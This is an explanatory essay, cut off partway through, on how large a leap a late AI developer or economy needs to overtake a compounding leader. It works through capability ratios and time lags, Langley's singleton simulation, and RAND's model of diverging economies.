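# How far a late challenger must leap to catch the leading AI system

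## What it means to catch a leader that is still improving

Companies and countries that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete to have the most capable systems. Some researchers think one of them could win this competition permanently. Better AI brings its owner money, data and faster research, which all help build still better AI. The lead therefore grows, and past some point a newcomer would need an enormous leap to overtake. The size of that leap depends first on how much the leader improves while the newcomer is catching up, because the newcomer has to match the system the leader will have by then, which may be far more capable than today's.

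The leader, or incumbent, is whichever AI system, firm or country is ahead at a given moment. A challenger enters later, or from behind, and tries to match or pass it. Suppose a challenger has a quarter of the leader's capability on some agreed measure. The leader doubles its capability every six months, and the challenger doubles every four because following is easier than discovering. The challenger reaches the leader's starting level after eight months, but the leader has improved in the meantime. The challenger gains only one doubling a year on the leader, so it takes two years to draw level. Over those two years its capability must grow 64-fold, although the initial gap was only fourfold. If it also doubled every six months, it would never catch up.

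It also matters who counts as the leader. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, considers an economy in which AI makes larger producers grow faster than smaller ones. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and because countries trade, the other three quarters could form a single bloc and outgrow it. But if America's allies are counted with it, their combined output is larger than that of the remaining countries.

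### Barriers, moats and the capability a challenger needs

Economists have argued over a version of this problem, which they call barriers to entry, since the 1950s. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) traces the argument to two definitions. Joe Bain defined a barrier to entry as an advantage of established sellers over potential entrants, reflected in how far the established firms can keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new rivals. George Stigler defined it as a cost of production that firms trying to enter an industry must bear but firms already in it do not.

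The definitions differ on whether the need for a huge plant and a great deal of capital is a barrier to entry. Bain considered it one because he had found that industries with this need earn high profits. Stigler did not, provided that newcomers have access to the same technology, since the incumbent once had to pay as well. McAfee and Mialon propose keeping both ideas under separate names. Their "economic" barrier is Stigler's, and their "antitrust" barrier is a cost that delays entry and thereby harms the public.

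Delay does little more than postpone competition in a static market, but it also makes the challenger's task harder when the leader keeps improving. If the challenger in the example above waits six months before it starts, the ratio it faces doubles, and catching up takes three years instead of two. McAfee and Mialon also explain why a firm might wait. When the market is uncertain and a firm cannot recover the money it spends to enter, waiting for better information is valuable. A firm considering a very large AI training run has that reason to wait, but the leader will be further ahead when it starts.

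"Moat" is a looser term for all of this. It means any lasting obstacle that keeps challengers from matching a leader, regardless of who else once had to overcome it.

Required starting capability is the lowest capability at which a challenger entering at a given date can still overtake the leader. If the challenger grows at a steadily faster rate than the leader, it eventually overtakes from any starting point, so a minimum exists only if there is a deadline. With a deadline of one year, the challenger above would have to start at half the leader's level. Because the leader's level doubles every six months, this requirement does too. When growth depends on capability itself, as the compounding argument assumes, a challenger that is behind also grows more slowly, so a minimum exists even without a deadline.

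### Three measures of a gap

The capability ratio is the leader's capability divided by the challenger's, on some stated measure. The time lag is how long after the leader the challenger reaches the same level. A third quantity is the money or compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models) that the challenger would need to close the gap. These three quantities are not interchangeable, though people treat them as if they were.

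The speed of progress determines what capability ratio a given lag implies. If capability doubles every *T* months and the challenger is *L* months behind, the ratio is 2 to the power *L*/*T*. A constant lag of three months is therefore a modest handicap when *T* is long but a severe one when *T* is short.

| Capability doubles every | Ratio at a three-month lag | Lag at a ratio of 8 |
|---|---|---|
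| 12 months | 1.2 | 36 months |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 18 months |
| 3 months | 2 | 9 months |
| 1 month | 8 | 3 months |

A challenger's lag in time can shrink even as the ratio of the leader's capability to its own grows. If capability doubles every six months, a challenger six months behind faces a ratio of 2. If capability then starts doubling every month and the challenger cuts its lag to two months, the lag has fallen by two thirds, but the ratio has risen to 4.

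Much faster progress is conceivable. In the discussion below *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson guesses that if AI systems took over AI research and progress exploded, a six-month lag would mean a gap of about six orders of magnitude in effective compute, which is compute scaled up to allow for better algorithms. A millionfold increase in six months implies a doubling roughly every nine days. Davidson's guess rests on a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, and nobody has observed such growth, but it shows how little anyone in such a world would learn from hearing that a challenger was "only six months behind."

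Measurements of real systems mostly give a time lag, because benchmark scores have no natural zero and a model that scores 60 is not twice as capable as one that scores 30. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how long before each new open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) a closed model first scored as high. By this method, GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index of hard benchmarks, was 3.4 months behind in June 2026. The best closed model at that time scored 60. The lag measures how long ago closed models reached 51, so it can't tell us how long GLM's developer will need to reach 60.

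The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind on its general index in the first part of 2026. A listing in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

A challenger's costs can grow even if its lag and the ratio of its costs to the leader's stay constant. In a hypothetical example, a leader spends $100 million on one year's system, $400 million on the next year's and $1.6 billion on the one after, and capability grows at a steady rate. A challenger that reproduces each system a year later for a quarter of the original cost pays $25 million, then $100 million, then $400 million. It may eventually run out of money without falling further behind.

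A challenger can match the leader's best model without matching its business. In the essay *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the research organisation RAND, argues that efficiency gains like those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek can close a gap in capability. But they may not close the gap in how widely an economy uses AI, and they leave the gap in data centres and chips unchanged.

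### Where the challenger starts

How far a challenger must leap depends heavily on whether it starts from nothing, from public knowledge, or from a copy or imitation of the leader's own system.

Suppose the leader has doubled its capability every six months for five years, which makes ten doublings. A challenger that has to start where the leader started faces a ratio of 1,024. If published research runs a year behind the leader's private work, a challenger that can use all of it faces a ratio of 4. One that obtains a copy of the leader's system and needs three months to get it running faces a ratio of 1.4. At the growth rates of the first example, in which the challenger gains one doubling a year, catching up takes ten years, two years or six months, respectively. Two people who agree about growth can therefore still differ several-hundredfold in their estimates of the leap, because they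 assume different starting points.

Hardly anyone in AI starts from nothing, since so much of the field's knowledge is published. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the limiting case, where every developer has the same algorithms or even the same source code. Developers then differ mainly in their access to compute and data. Openness also improves small groups' odds. When each developer must make every discovery in-house, a group twice the size of another has more than twice the chance of winning. When the winner is whoever adds one last insight to a shared stock, a group's chance is only roughly proportional to its size.

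Copies of the leading system vary in how closely they match it. Stealing the trained parameters would give a challenger the system as it stood that day. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one, produces an imitation, and the challenger can repeat it for as long as it has access to the outputs. Neither method provides the leader's computers or staff, and both kinds of copy go out of date. If a challenger steals the leader's current system in January, its copy will be a year out of date by the next January unless it can improve the system as fast as the owner does.

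### What widens a lead and what narrows it

Whether a lead lasts depends on the balance of several forces that work at different speeds. The one that worries people most is self-improvement feedback, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. If the leader and the challenger grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. Davidson gives the example of two economies growing at the same exponential rate, where one that starts eight times larger is still eight times larger a century later. The ratio widens only if the larger economy grows at a faster rate because it is larger. In a growth equation for AI, this means that the growth rate rises with capability. The threshold is the level above which self-improvement feedback makes growth faster than exponential.

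Other feedback loops need no AI researchers. People who use a product generate data that help improve it, and the better product draws more users. Income from the current system pays for new data centres. A firm that produces or deploys at scale gets better at it through practice, which economists call learning by doing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), the full report behind the essay, finds that such loops can be enough on their own to make a gap grow without end, a regime it calls decisive economic advantage.

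Imitation helps challengers catch up. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting technology that already existed. Davidson sees the same effect in AI, where OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and one published graph were enough to make such systems much easier to reproduce. Researchers and interns who change employers carry ideas with them, as Bostrom notes, although putting even a freely shared idea to work takes time and effort. Diminishing returns also help challengers. If each improvement takes more effort than the last, the leader slows down first and those behind it narrow the gap. A change of technology can also make the leader's data, equipment and skill less valuable, if the new method makes little use of them.

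In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about whether imitation would keep up if progress became very fast. Kokotajlo argues that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's AI makes progress a hundred times faster than before and rivals still need months to take a product apart, they learn how to build something long obsolete. Davidson replies that if AI speeds up invention a hundredfold, it should speed up copying as well, because the copier has the same kind of help and better clues. They disagree largely about whether the rival's AI is comparable to the leader's. Kokotajlo grants that copying might accelerate nearly as much as invention if both sides had comparable systems, and Davidson grants that a rival using much weaker ones could plausibly be too slow. Imitation is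 therefore least dependable where the capability ratio is already large.

### When a lead becomes control

Two of Bostrom's terms describe extreme outcomes of this process. A decisive strategic advantage (Bostrom, 2014) is a lead in technology and other respects large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. An agency with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton by using its lead to stop everyone else from catching up. The gap would then stay open even if the leader's growth slowed.

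The size of the lead needed for a decisive strategic advantage is unsettled. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one side could still gain such an advantage even if progress is gradual. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* later restated the argument more carefully and explained that a key part of it was "importantly flawed" because, if the leader produces only a small fraction of general progress, its lead in time shrinks automatically as that progress speeds up.

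### The choice of cases

Two formal models show that a lead compounds under stated assumptions, but case studies are needed to tell whether those assumptions hold. Three cases come from AI as of late 2026, and they differ in where the challenger starts and which feedback is at work: a laboratory whose own AI does much of its research, the open-weight developers who follow the closed frontier, and laboratories that entered late or came back after falling behind. Because AI is still young, two more cases come from web search and chipmaking, which have decades of history in which to see whether challengers caught up. Search leaders improved by using their users' data, and chipmaking leaders by reinvesting income and gaining practice. For each case, the useful facts are where the challenger started, what made the gap grow or shrink, and when catching up became impractical. Search and chipmaking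 were chosen because a leader's advantage reinforced itself there. They can show how that process works but not how often it happens, because markets in which an early leader lost its place were never candidates.

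## A simulated race in which the barrier grows a millionfold

Nathan Langley, a physics undergraduate at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro who works independently, has simulated a very pure form of the compounding argument. Several agents start at slightly different levels of capability and compete for resources, which they use to improve themselves. One of them usually ends up so far ahead that the others no longer matter. Langley presents the model in *The Singleton Attractor* (May 2026) and in an earlier post, *Godlike Causal Eventuality*. He argues that Bostrom's singleton is an attractor, a state towards which a system moves from many different starting points. In the simulation, the capability a newcomer needs rises from 3 times to more than a million times the leader's original level in about three units of time.

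### The growth equation

Each agent's capability is a single number, S, which grows according to the equation

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the rate at which capability grows, and β sets how that rate depends on the capability already reached. If β is positive, returns diminish and growth is slower than exponential. At β = 0.5, for example, capability grows roughly with the square of time. If β is zero, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If β is negative, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and capability becomes infinite at a definite date.

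A quantity that keeps doubling can reach infinity in a finite time if the doubling times shrink fast enough. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines chip designers who are software running on the chips they design. If human designers double computing speed every 18 months, the software designers take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, and they reach infinite speed after 36 months. Yudkowsky offers this as a reason to expect research to speed up substantially once researchers can improve their own minds, not as a forecast.

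Langley credits the growth equation to Yudkowsky, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), traces its exponent to a 1995 economic model by Charles Jones. In that model, the speed of technological progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ and on existing technology raised to the power 1−β. Jones's β is positive because ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth.

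The result can change if AI does the research. More efficient AI then amounts to more researchers, and Ord shows that this adds λ to the exponent on technology, making it 1+λ−β. If λ is 0.7 and Jones's β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.3, the same as in Langley's equation when its own β is −0.3. Growth can therefore become faster than exponential even though ideas are as hard to find as before. This gives Langley's model a possible mechanism, though "technology" here means how efficiently AI uses computers, which is narrower than intelligence.

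### Why one agent pulls away

The agents compete for resources, and each agent's share is proportional to its capability raised to a power α. When α is 1, an agent twice as capable as its only rival gets two thirds of the resources, and when α is 2, it gets four fifths. The larger share makes the agent grow faster, which increases its share again.

Langley combines this with competitive exclusion, the ecological principle that if two species live on the same food, the one that multiplies slightly faster eventually displaces the other. The process can be very slow. If one agent's capability grows exponentially at a rate of 1.01 per time unit and the other's at 1.00, the first takes about 690 time units to become a thousand times as capable as the second.

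The explosive results depend on A4, the most important of the model's five assumptions. Under A4, β turns negative at a threshold T that agents can reach. Langley ran the same two-agent race with and without this change. After 6.8 time units, the leader was 1.55 times as capable as its rival without the change and more than 19 million times as capable with it. Competition for resources reinforces the lead, but A4 accounts for most of the explosive growth in the gap.

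In 200 runs with ten agents each, the agent that started ahead won every time. This is a check on the program more than a discovery about competition, and Langley presents it that way. Two agents that follow the same deterministic rules can't change places, because they would first have to draw level, and from then on they would stay identical. Langley describes the derivations behind the model as proof sketches and the findings as numerical results, so the claim that a singleton is inevitable has weaker support than a mathematical theorem would.

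After 15 time units, the leading simulated agent was on average about 265,000 times as capable as the follower when the two drew on exactly the same resources. It was still 1,103 times as capable when they shared none, which surprised Langley. Langley takes this as a correction to the suggestion by Bostrom and others that several powerful agents could coexist if each had its own resources. In Langley's view, the agent with the head start reaches the threshold first whether or not anyone competes with it.

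That is true of the capability ratio but not of the time lag. If the two agents have equally rich territories and no contact, the follower moves along exactly the same path as the leader, a fixed time later, so it also crosses the threshold. The lead would become permanent only if the leader used that interval to stop the follower, and the growth equation alone doesn't make it do so.

### What the millionfold barrier measures

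Langley let a leader cross the threshold and measured how capable a newcomer had to be to displace it. At the crossing, a newcomer needed 3 times the leader's original capability. It needed 19 times after 1.1 time units, 2,356 times after 2.1 and more than a million times after 3.2. Langley concludes that late entry is a realistic threat only before the leader crosses the threshold.

A hand calculation shows where these figures come from. Suppose T is 3, β is −0.3 above T, and the leader has all the resources. Its capability then takes 0.45 time units to double from 3 to 6, 0.37 to double again and 0.30 to double a third time. Each doubling takes 19% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 3^(−0.3)/0.3, or about 2.4 time units, after which capability is infinite.

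The length of the model's time unit depends on what is being modelled. Langley sets it at 10 million years for civilisations in space. For an AI laboratory, it depends on how fast capability grows. If the leader starts out at a pace that would double its capability every six months, one time unit is almost nine months, and the leader's capability takes about 21 months to grow from the threshold to infinity.

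The same equation gives the leader's capability at each of the moments when Langley measured the barrier:

| Time units after the crossing | Capability a newcomer needs, as simulated | Leader's own capability, from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 19 | 23 |
| 2.1 | 2,356 | about 3,150 |
| 3.2 | over 1,000,000 | infinite since 2.4 |

Both columns use a starting level of 1, and they nearly match. Some difference is expected because β changes smoothly around the threshold in the simulation but jumps in the hand calculation. The barrier thus appears to be just the leader's capability when the newcomer arrives, as a multiple of its starting capability. This reading fits Langley's wording in *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, which states the barrier as a multiple of the incumbent's "original capability."

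In the equations, arriving first gives the leader no protection beyond its current capability. Suppose a newcomer arrives 2.1 time units after the crossing with a capability of 2,400, when the leader is at 2,356. The newcomer immediately gets the larger share of resources, grows faster and wins. As a multiple of the leader's current capability, the barrier is always 1. The starting capability a newcomer needs rises a millionfold only because the leader's capability does.

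Real incumbents have more protection than the leader in Langley's model, where resources go to the more capable agent at once. A company keeps its data centres, staff and long-term contracts when a better system appears elsewhere. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), which Langley names as the closest earlier work, compute, data, energy and capital each build up over time under their own equation. That framework has only one agent and so no race, but if two agents competed under such rules, a newcomer with the better system could still lose because the leader owned most of the machines. Langley's model may make late entry look too easy in this respect.

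### Newcomers who start from public knowledge

A newcomer faces the full barrier only if it has to start where the leader originally did. Suppose it can use everything in the public domain, and that public knowledge trails the leader by half a time unit. When the leader is at 23, public knowledge is at about 8, and the newcomer has to make up a factor of 3. One time unit later, the leader is at 3,150 and public knowledge is at 118. The factor is now 27, far smaller than 3,150.

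But this factor also grows without limit. Another 0.2 time units later, the leader has reached 130,000 and the newcomer is behind by a factor of about 420, even though its lag in time hasn't changed. To keep newcomers within a factor of two, public knowledge would have to trail the leader by no more than 23% of the time left until capability becomes infinite, which is about twelve weeks when a year remains and one week when a month remains.

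The outcome is different if knowledge leaks in proportion to capability. If anyone who reads the public literature can build a system a tenth as capable as the leader's, the factor stays at 10 however fast the leader grows. If a newcomer can copy the leader's system exactly, the factor is 1. Langley's equations don't determine what a newcomer knows when it enters.

Even a factor of ten is too much to overcome in this model. An agent that enters behind the leader stays behind, barring lucky shocks, because it can't learn from the leader afterwards. Langley's agents never imitate one another, hire one another's researchers or train on one another's outputs. RAND's model of two competing economies removes this obstacle by including a catch-up force that gets stronger as the gap widens.

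Yudkowsky considered both a race in which many projects share or sell their innovations and laggards catch up, and one in which a single project leaves everyone behind. He thought the second more likely, because large enough returns to self-improvement would outweigh everything else. If someone found a trick that led to superintelligence five seconds later, the runner-up would be unlikely to find it in those same five seconds. But computer chess had improved faster once programmers published their code, which made him take the first scenario more seriously. As in the exchange between Davidson and Kokotajlo, much depends on whether knowledge spreads as fast as the leader improves.

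### Luck, crowding and coalitions

A follower can overtake the leader in Langley's model if growth is partly random. Langley gave one of two agents a 10% head start, added random shocks to growth, and ran the model 300 times at each noise level. The initial leader always won when the shocks were tiny. It won 74% of the time at a noise level of 0.079, 58% at 0.234, and 47% at 1.0, which is indistinguishable from chance over 300 runs. The post also reported that one agent came to dominate in every run, whatever the noise level. *The Singleton Attractor* later corrected that claim, so randomness can affect whether a singleton forms as well as which agent becomes one.

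In another experiment new agents kept arriving at random moments. Their capabilities came from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. The table shows how often Langley found that the original leader survived:

| Newcomers per time unit, on average | Runs in which the leader survived |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 88% |
| 1.00 | 48% |
| 6.31 | 0% |

Langley attributes this to crowding, which keeps any agent from collecting enough resources to cross the threshold quickly. Frequent entry of newcomers also gives more chances for a strong one to appear. If their capabilities follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 1, one in nine exceeds 3, so a leader still near the threshold will soon meet a stronger newcomer. Only one in 361 exceeds 19, and only about one in 5.5 million exceeds 2,356. The leader becomes safe because its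 capability keeps growing while the distribution of newcomers' capabilities stays the same. If each generation of newcomers started from a higher level of public knowledge, the leader would remain vulnerable for longer.

Langley fitted a formula to many runs and found that doubling the number of agents nearly doubles the time until one of them is ten times ahead, while doubling the initial gap between them shortens that time by only about a tenth. A small early lead is therefore a poor guide to how soon the race will end, although without randomness the early leader always wins.

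Resources can also outweigh the ability to self-improve. In *The Singleton Attractor*, a 2.9-fold head start can be enough to starve a self-improving rival of resources. With two agents and α = 1, that head start leaves the rival with about a quarter of the resources. A rival with better prospects can therefore lose before it reaches the level at which those prospects would matter.

Langley tested whether weaker agents could do the same to a leader by combining. A coalition of eight competed against one agent that was 10% more capable than each of them. Together the eight received 88% of the resources, but they divided them equally, so each got 11% while the single agent got 12% and crossed the threshold first. This result depends on the equal division. If the coalition had given its whole 88% to one member, that member would have been far ahead. Langley accepts that a complete merger would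 work, but points out that it would still produce one dominant agent.

Langley also let all the followers pool their resources against whoever was leading at each moment, and reports that this changed the winner but didn't prevent a singleton. It took an average of 10.09 time units for one agent to get ten times ahead, both with pooling and without any cooperation. An intervention strong enough to change the winner would be unlikely to leave that average the same to two decimal places. The pooling may have had no effect on these runs at all, so they are weak evidence that coalitions can't prevent a singleton.

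### Why capability would not become infinite

The simulation can't follow the equation all the way, because capability in the exact solution becomes infinite at 2.4 time units. By 3.2, the solution no longer has a value. "Over a million" is therefore the limit at which the simulation stops counting, and its builder could have set it at a thousand or a trillion. Ord argues that an infinity in such a model marks where the model must fail and some process it leaves out must take over. The model can still be accurate over a large range of capability before then.

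Langley leaves out the time it takes to build the next system. AI improves in rounds, because each new system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that capability can't become infinite by a given date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If each round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements add up to a finite total. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could come arbitrarily close to zero.

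Langley's figures change greatly if the leader starts at the threshold as before but improves only once every half time unit, at the speed its capability allowed at the start of the round. After 2.5 time units, the leader's capability is about 100, whereas in the original equation it has already reached infinity. After 3 it is about 300, and after 3.5 it is about 1,100. Growth is still faster than exponential, and a newcomer at the leader's original level still has no chance. But the barrier at three time units is in the hundreds, and a newcomer that started two rounds behind the leader would face a ratio of about 7.5.

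Research may also run into a limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a field in which existing methods can raise capability only to a ceiling. As AI approaches the ceiling, each further step gets harder, and eventually the difficulty rises faster than AI's ability to overcome it. Self-improvement then stops amplifying itself. A new architecture or scientific discovery could raise the ceiling and restart the process.

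A ceiling makes the widening gap between leader and challenger narrow again, as other diminishing returns do. If the challenger stays half a time unit behind, the ratio between them may rise into the hundreds and then fall back towards 1. The gap narrows only if the leader hasn't taken nearly all the resources or shut down its rivals by then.

### Comparing the model with real progress

*The Singleton Attractor* also compares its simulation with real data on the compute used to train AI models and the scores of AI systems on five benchmarks. Langley found no significant acceleration. This neither refutes nor supports A4, which is about growth above the threshold, because the systems in the data may all have been below it. Estimates of how much further progress AI research yields as AI improves are more direct evidence about A4.

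Neither type of data is well suited to detecting the change. Training compute is something developers buy, and it can grow steadily while the algorithms that use it improve faster and faster. A benchmark scored in percent can't go above 100, so its curve flattens as systems approach a perfect score, even if progress is accelerating.

The choice of scale can also create or remove an acceleration. Ord's example is chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A player with million-to-one odds of beating another is rated 2,400 points higher. Langley's S can represent either kind of number, and the same history of progress could imply a different β for each.

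Langley's model also gives each agent only one S, so an agent that is behind is behind at everything. Real systems can be strong at programming and weak at something else, so a challenger could enter where the leader is weak, earn money there and use it to improve in other areas.

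## RAND's model of two competing economies

A challenger can trail the leader in the quality of its AI, in how widely its economy uses that AI, or in the chips and data centres that run it. Langley's simulation combines these three gaps into one number. Sytsma's model, which RAND published in February 2026, keeps them separate and lets each one close. Its leader and challenger are two economies, or blocs of economies, that have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a human can do.

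Sytsma distinguishes between two situations that look alike at first: a temporary head start, which fades, and a decisive economic advantage, in which feedback keeps widening any lead. "Decisive economic advantage" refers to income, not military or political power. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise argues that a country with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, and might fail.

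### Three gaps and the equations that link them

The gaps in technology (*x*), deployment (*z*) and hardware (*h*) are each the natural logarithm of a ratio. The two economies have equally good technology when *x* is 0, and the leader's is twice as good when *x* is 0.69 and a hundred times as good when *x* is 4.6. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a tenfold lead becomes a hundredfold one.

The gaps change every year according to three equations:

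dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which comes from advantages outside the model that last between 3 and 24 months before fading. If φ is 0.5 and nothing else happens, the leader's technology is 65% better than the challenger's after a year.

Each of the three λs describes how one gap changes by itself. A negative λ means the gap shrinks as the challenger copies technology, adopts it or builds its own data centres. At λx = −0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means better technology helps the leader extend its technological lead. This is how the model includes self-improvement feedback.

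The other terms connect the gaps. β measures learning by doing, the improvement in AI that comes from using it more widely. (Langley's equation used β for diminishing returns.) The coefficient ρ measures how strongly better technology speeds up deployment, and μ measures how strongly a lead in income, *y*, speeds up the building of hardware. Hardware becomes scarce in the model when the leader is further ahead in deployment than in hardware. The τ term then holds deployment back, and learning depends on the hardware gap instead.

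Income per person depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories. If capital adjusts fast, the income gap, measured in logarithms, is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. If capital adjusts slowly, the income gap is at first only 70% of that sum. A tenfold lead in productivity then produces a fivefold lead in income at first, which approaches tenfold as the leader accumulates capital.

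Once the head start has faded, doubling all the gaps doubles the speed at which they change. Whether the gaps grow or shrink in the long run therefore depends on the coefficients, and the size of the initial lead affects only how long this takes. The model therefore has no minimum capability that a challenger must start with to catch up. If the system is stable, even a challenger that is a hundredfold behind eventually closes in on the leader, whereas a 1% gap eventually grows to a hundredfold if the system is unstable.

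### How a lead can grow without self-improvement

Suppose that there is no self-improvement feedback, so all three λs are negative, and that hardware is plentiful. A constant deployment gap pushes up the technology gap through learning by doing until imitation cancels the push. That happens when the technology gap is β/|λx| times the deployment gap. A technology gap of that size in turn supports a deployment gap ρ/|λz| times as large. One trip around the loop thus multiplies the original gap by βρ/(λxλz). If this is more than 1, the lead feeds itself, which gives Sytsma's first condition for divergence:

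βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. When hardware is scarce, a longer loop replaces it. Income pays for hardware, hardware allows more deployment, deployment brings learning, and better technology raises income. With fast capital, the condition becomes:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Sytsma gives two sets of illustrative values that show how much depends on hardware. The "stable gap" values set every λ to −0.15, β to 0.2, ρ to 0.4 and μ to 0.05. The "flywheel" values make catch-up faster by setting every λ to −0.2, but make feedback much stronger by setting β and ρ to 0.9 and μ to 0.1. The last column, derived from the same equations, gives the eventual speed of change on the logarithmic scale.

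| Values | Hardware | Condition | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable gap | Plentiful | 0.08 > 0.0225 | Diverges | Gap doubles every 5 years |
| Stable gap | Scarce | 0.010 < 0.015 | Converges | Gap halves every 32 years |
| Flywheel | Plentiful | 0.81 > 0.04 | Diverges | Gap doubles every year |
| Flywheel | Scarce | 0.09 > 0.02 | Diverges | Gap doubles every 4.5 years |

So the "stable gap" is stable only while hardware is scarce. Even then it slowly closes. A fourfold lead would take 32 years to shrink to twofold, so the gap looks permanent in a 20-year simulation.

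Scarce hardware slows the leader down in all of these examples, but it can also protect the leader's position. If the leader is a hundred times as rich as the challenger and spends a tenth of its income on hardware, its yearly hardware spending is ten times the challenger's entire output. The challenger can then know exactly how to build the leader's AI but lack the hardware to run much of it.

This reinvestment moat may be stronger in reality than in Sytsma's model, which omits any direct effect of hardware on research. Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this could make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

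Parrack also puts the American lead over China at about nine to one in total compute but only a few months in research. If two economies entered the age of AGI with that hardware gap, the leader would have to out-deploy the challenger by more than nine to one before hardware became scarce in Sytsma's sense. Until then, the plentiful-hardware condition would apply, which is much easier to meet.

### Four thousand simulated rivalries

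Nobody knows most of these coefficients for an economy with AGI, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. β and ρ could be anything from 0 to 1. The range for λz is based on how fast smartphones spread. The range for μ runs from spending 0.3% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, roughly the present level, to 10%, which would resemble wartime mobilisation. Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with four lengths of head start and two speeds of capital adjustment.

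| Head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold income gap, fast capital | Same, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converged, whatever the head start. The rest were unstable but did not reach a hundredfold gap within 20 years, and their average gap at the end was only 1.3-fold. A country could therefore be on a path to economic irrelevance for two decades with little sign of it in its relative income.

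Self-improvement feedback was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96%. Hardware reinvestment drove 80 of the remaining 82, and the flywheel drove only two. Given Sytsma's ranges, about six in seven draws without self-improvement meet the flywheel's own condition. But deployment usually grows faster than hardware, so hardware soon becomes scarce, and then the lead can keep growing only through reinvestment.

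Sytsma reports that the median time to reach the hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took about three years.

### Why the frequencies are not probabilities

The range Sytsma chose for λx largely determines these results, so they do not mean there is a 50% chance of economic dominance. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five draws out of eight. In this model, any positive λx makes the system unstable, however weak the other feedbacks are.

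The results are more informative when split by this assumption. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and about 78% of them reached the hundredfold gap. About 5% of the remaining 1,500 or so reached it. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that self-improvement outruns imitation would get an overall figure of about 20% from the same simulations, instead of 51%.

λx may not be positive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports estimates, from studies of past software and AI algorithms, that progress does not accelerate without additional feedback loops. Having AI do the research could supply such a loop, but λx is positive only if the loop is also stronger than imitation.

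The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes the leader's software improve four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the resulting difference survives imitation. The technology gap would then widen by about 0.5 a year. In the equation, however, λx multiplies the existing gap, so a value of 0.5 widens the gap at this rate only when the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good. The feedback is weaker than the calculation implies at smaller gaps and stronger at larger ones.

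The lower limit may understate how quickly a challenger can imitate the leader. At −0.30, the fastest catch-up Sytsma allows, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a race in which diffusion closes about a tenth of the capability gap every month, so the gap halves in six and a half months. Gan chose this rate to match a scenario in which a challenger six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped.

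If technology spread that fast in Sytsma's model, λx would be about −1.3. With the "stable gap" values, the two economies would then converge even with plentiful hardware. With the "flywheel" values, they would diverge only until deployment outgrew hardware, and then converge. The two models measure different things, and knowledge of how to build an AI model probably spreads faster than technology does through a whole economy. But Sytsma's range excludes the possibility that both spread within months.

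### Acting against a fivefold lead

Sytsma also tested what outsiders could do about a growing lead. For each run that reached a hundredfold gap, Sytsma restarted the simulation from the moment the leader became five times as rich, with some of the coefficients changed.

One package, "full-stack denial", represents tight controls on the leader's advanced chips and obstacles to building more hardware. Its strong form cuts learning by doing and hardware reinvestment by 30%, tightens the hardware bottleneck, and lowers λx by 0.06. "Ecosystem containment" represents measures such as technical standards and procurement rules that keep the leader's AI out of other markets. It mainly weakens the link between better technology and wider deployment.

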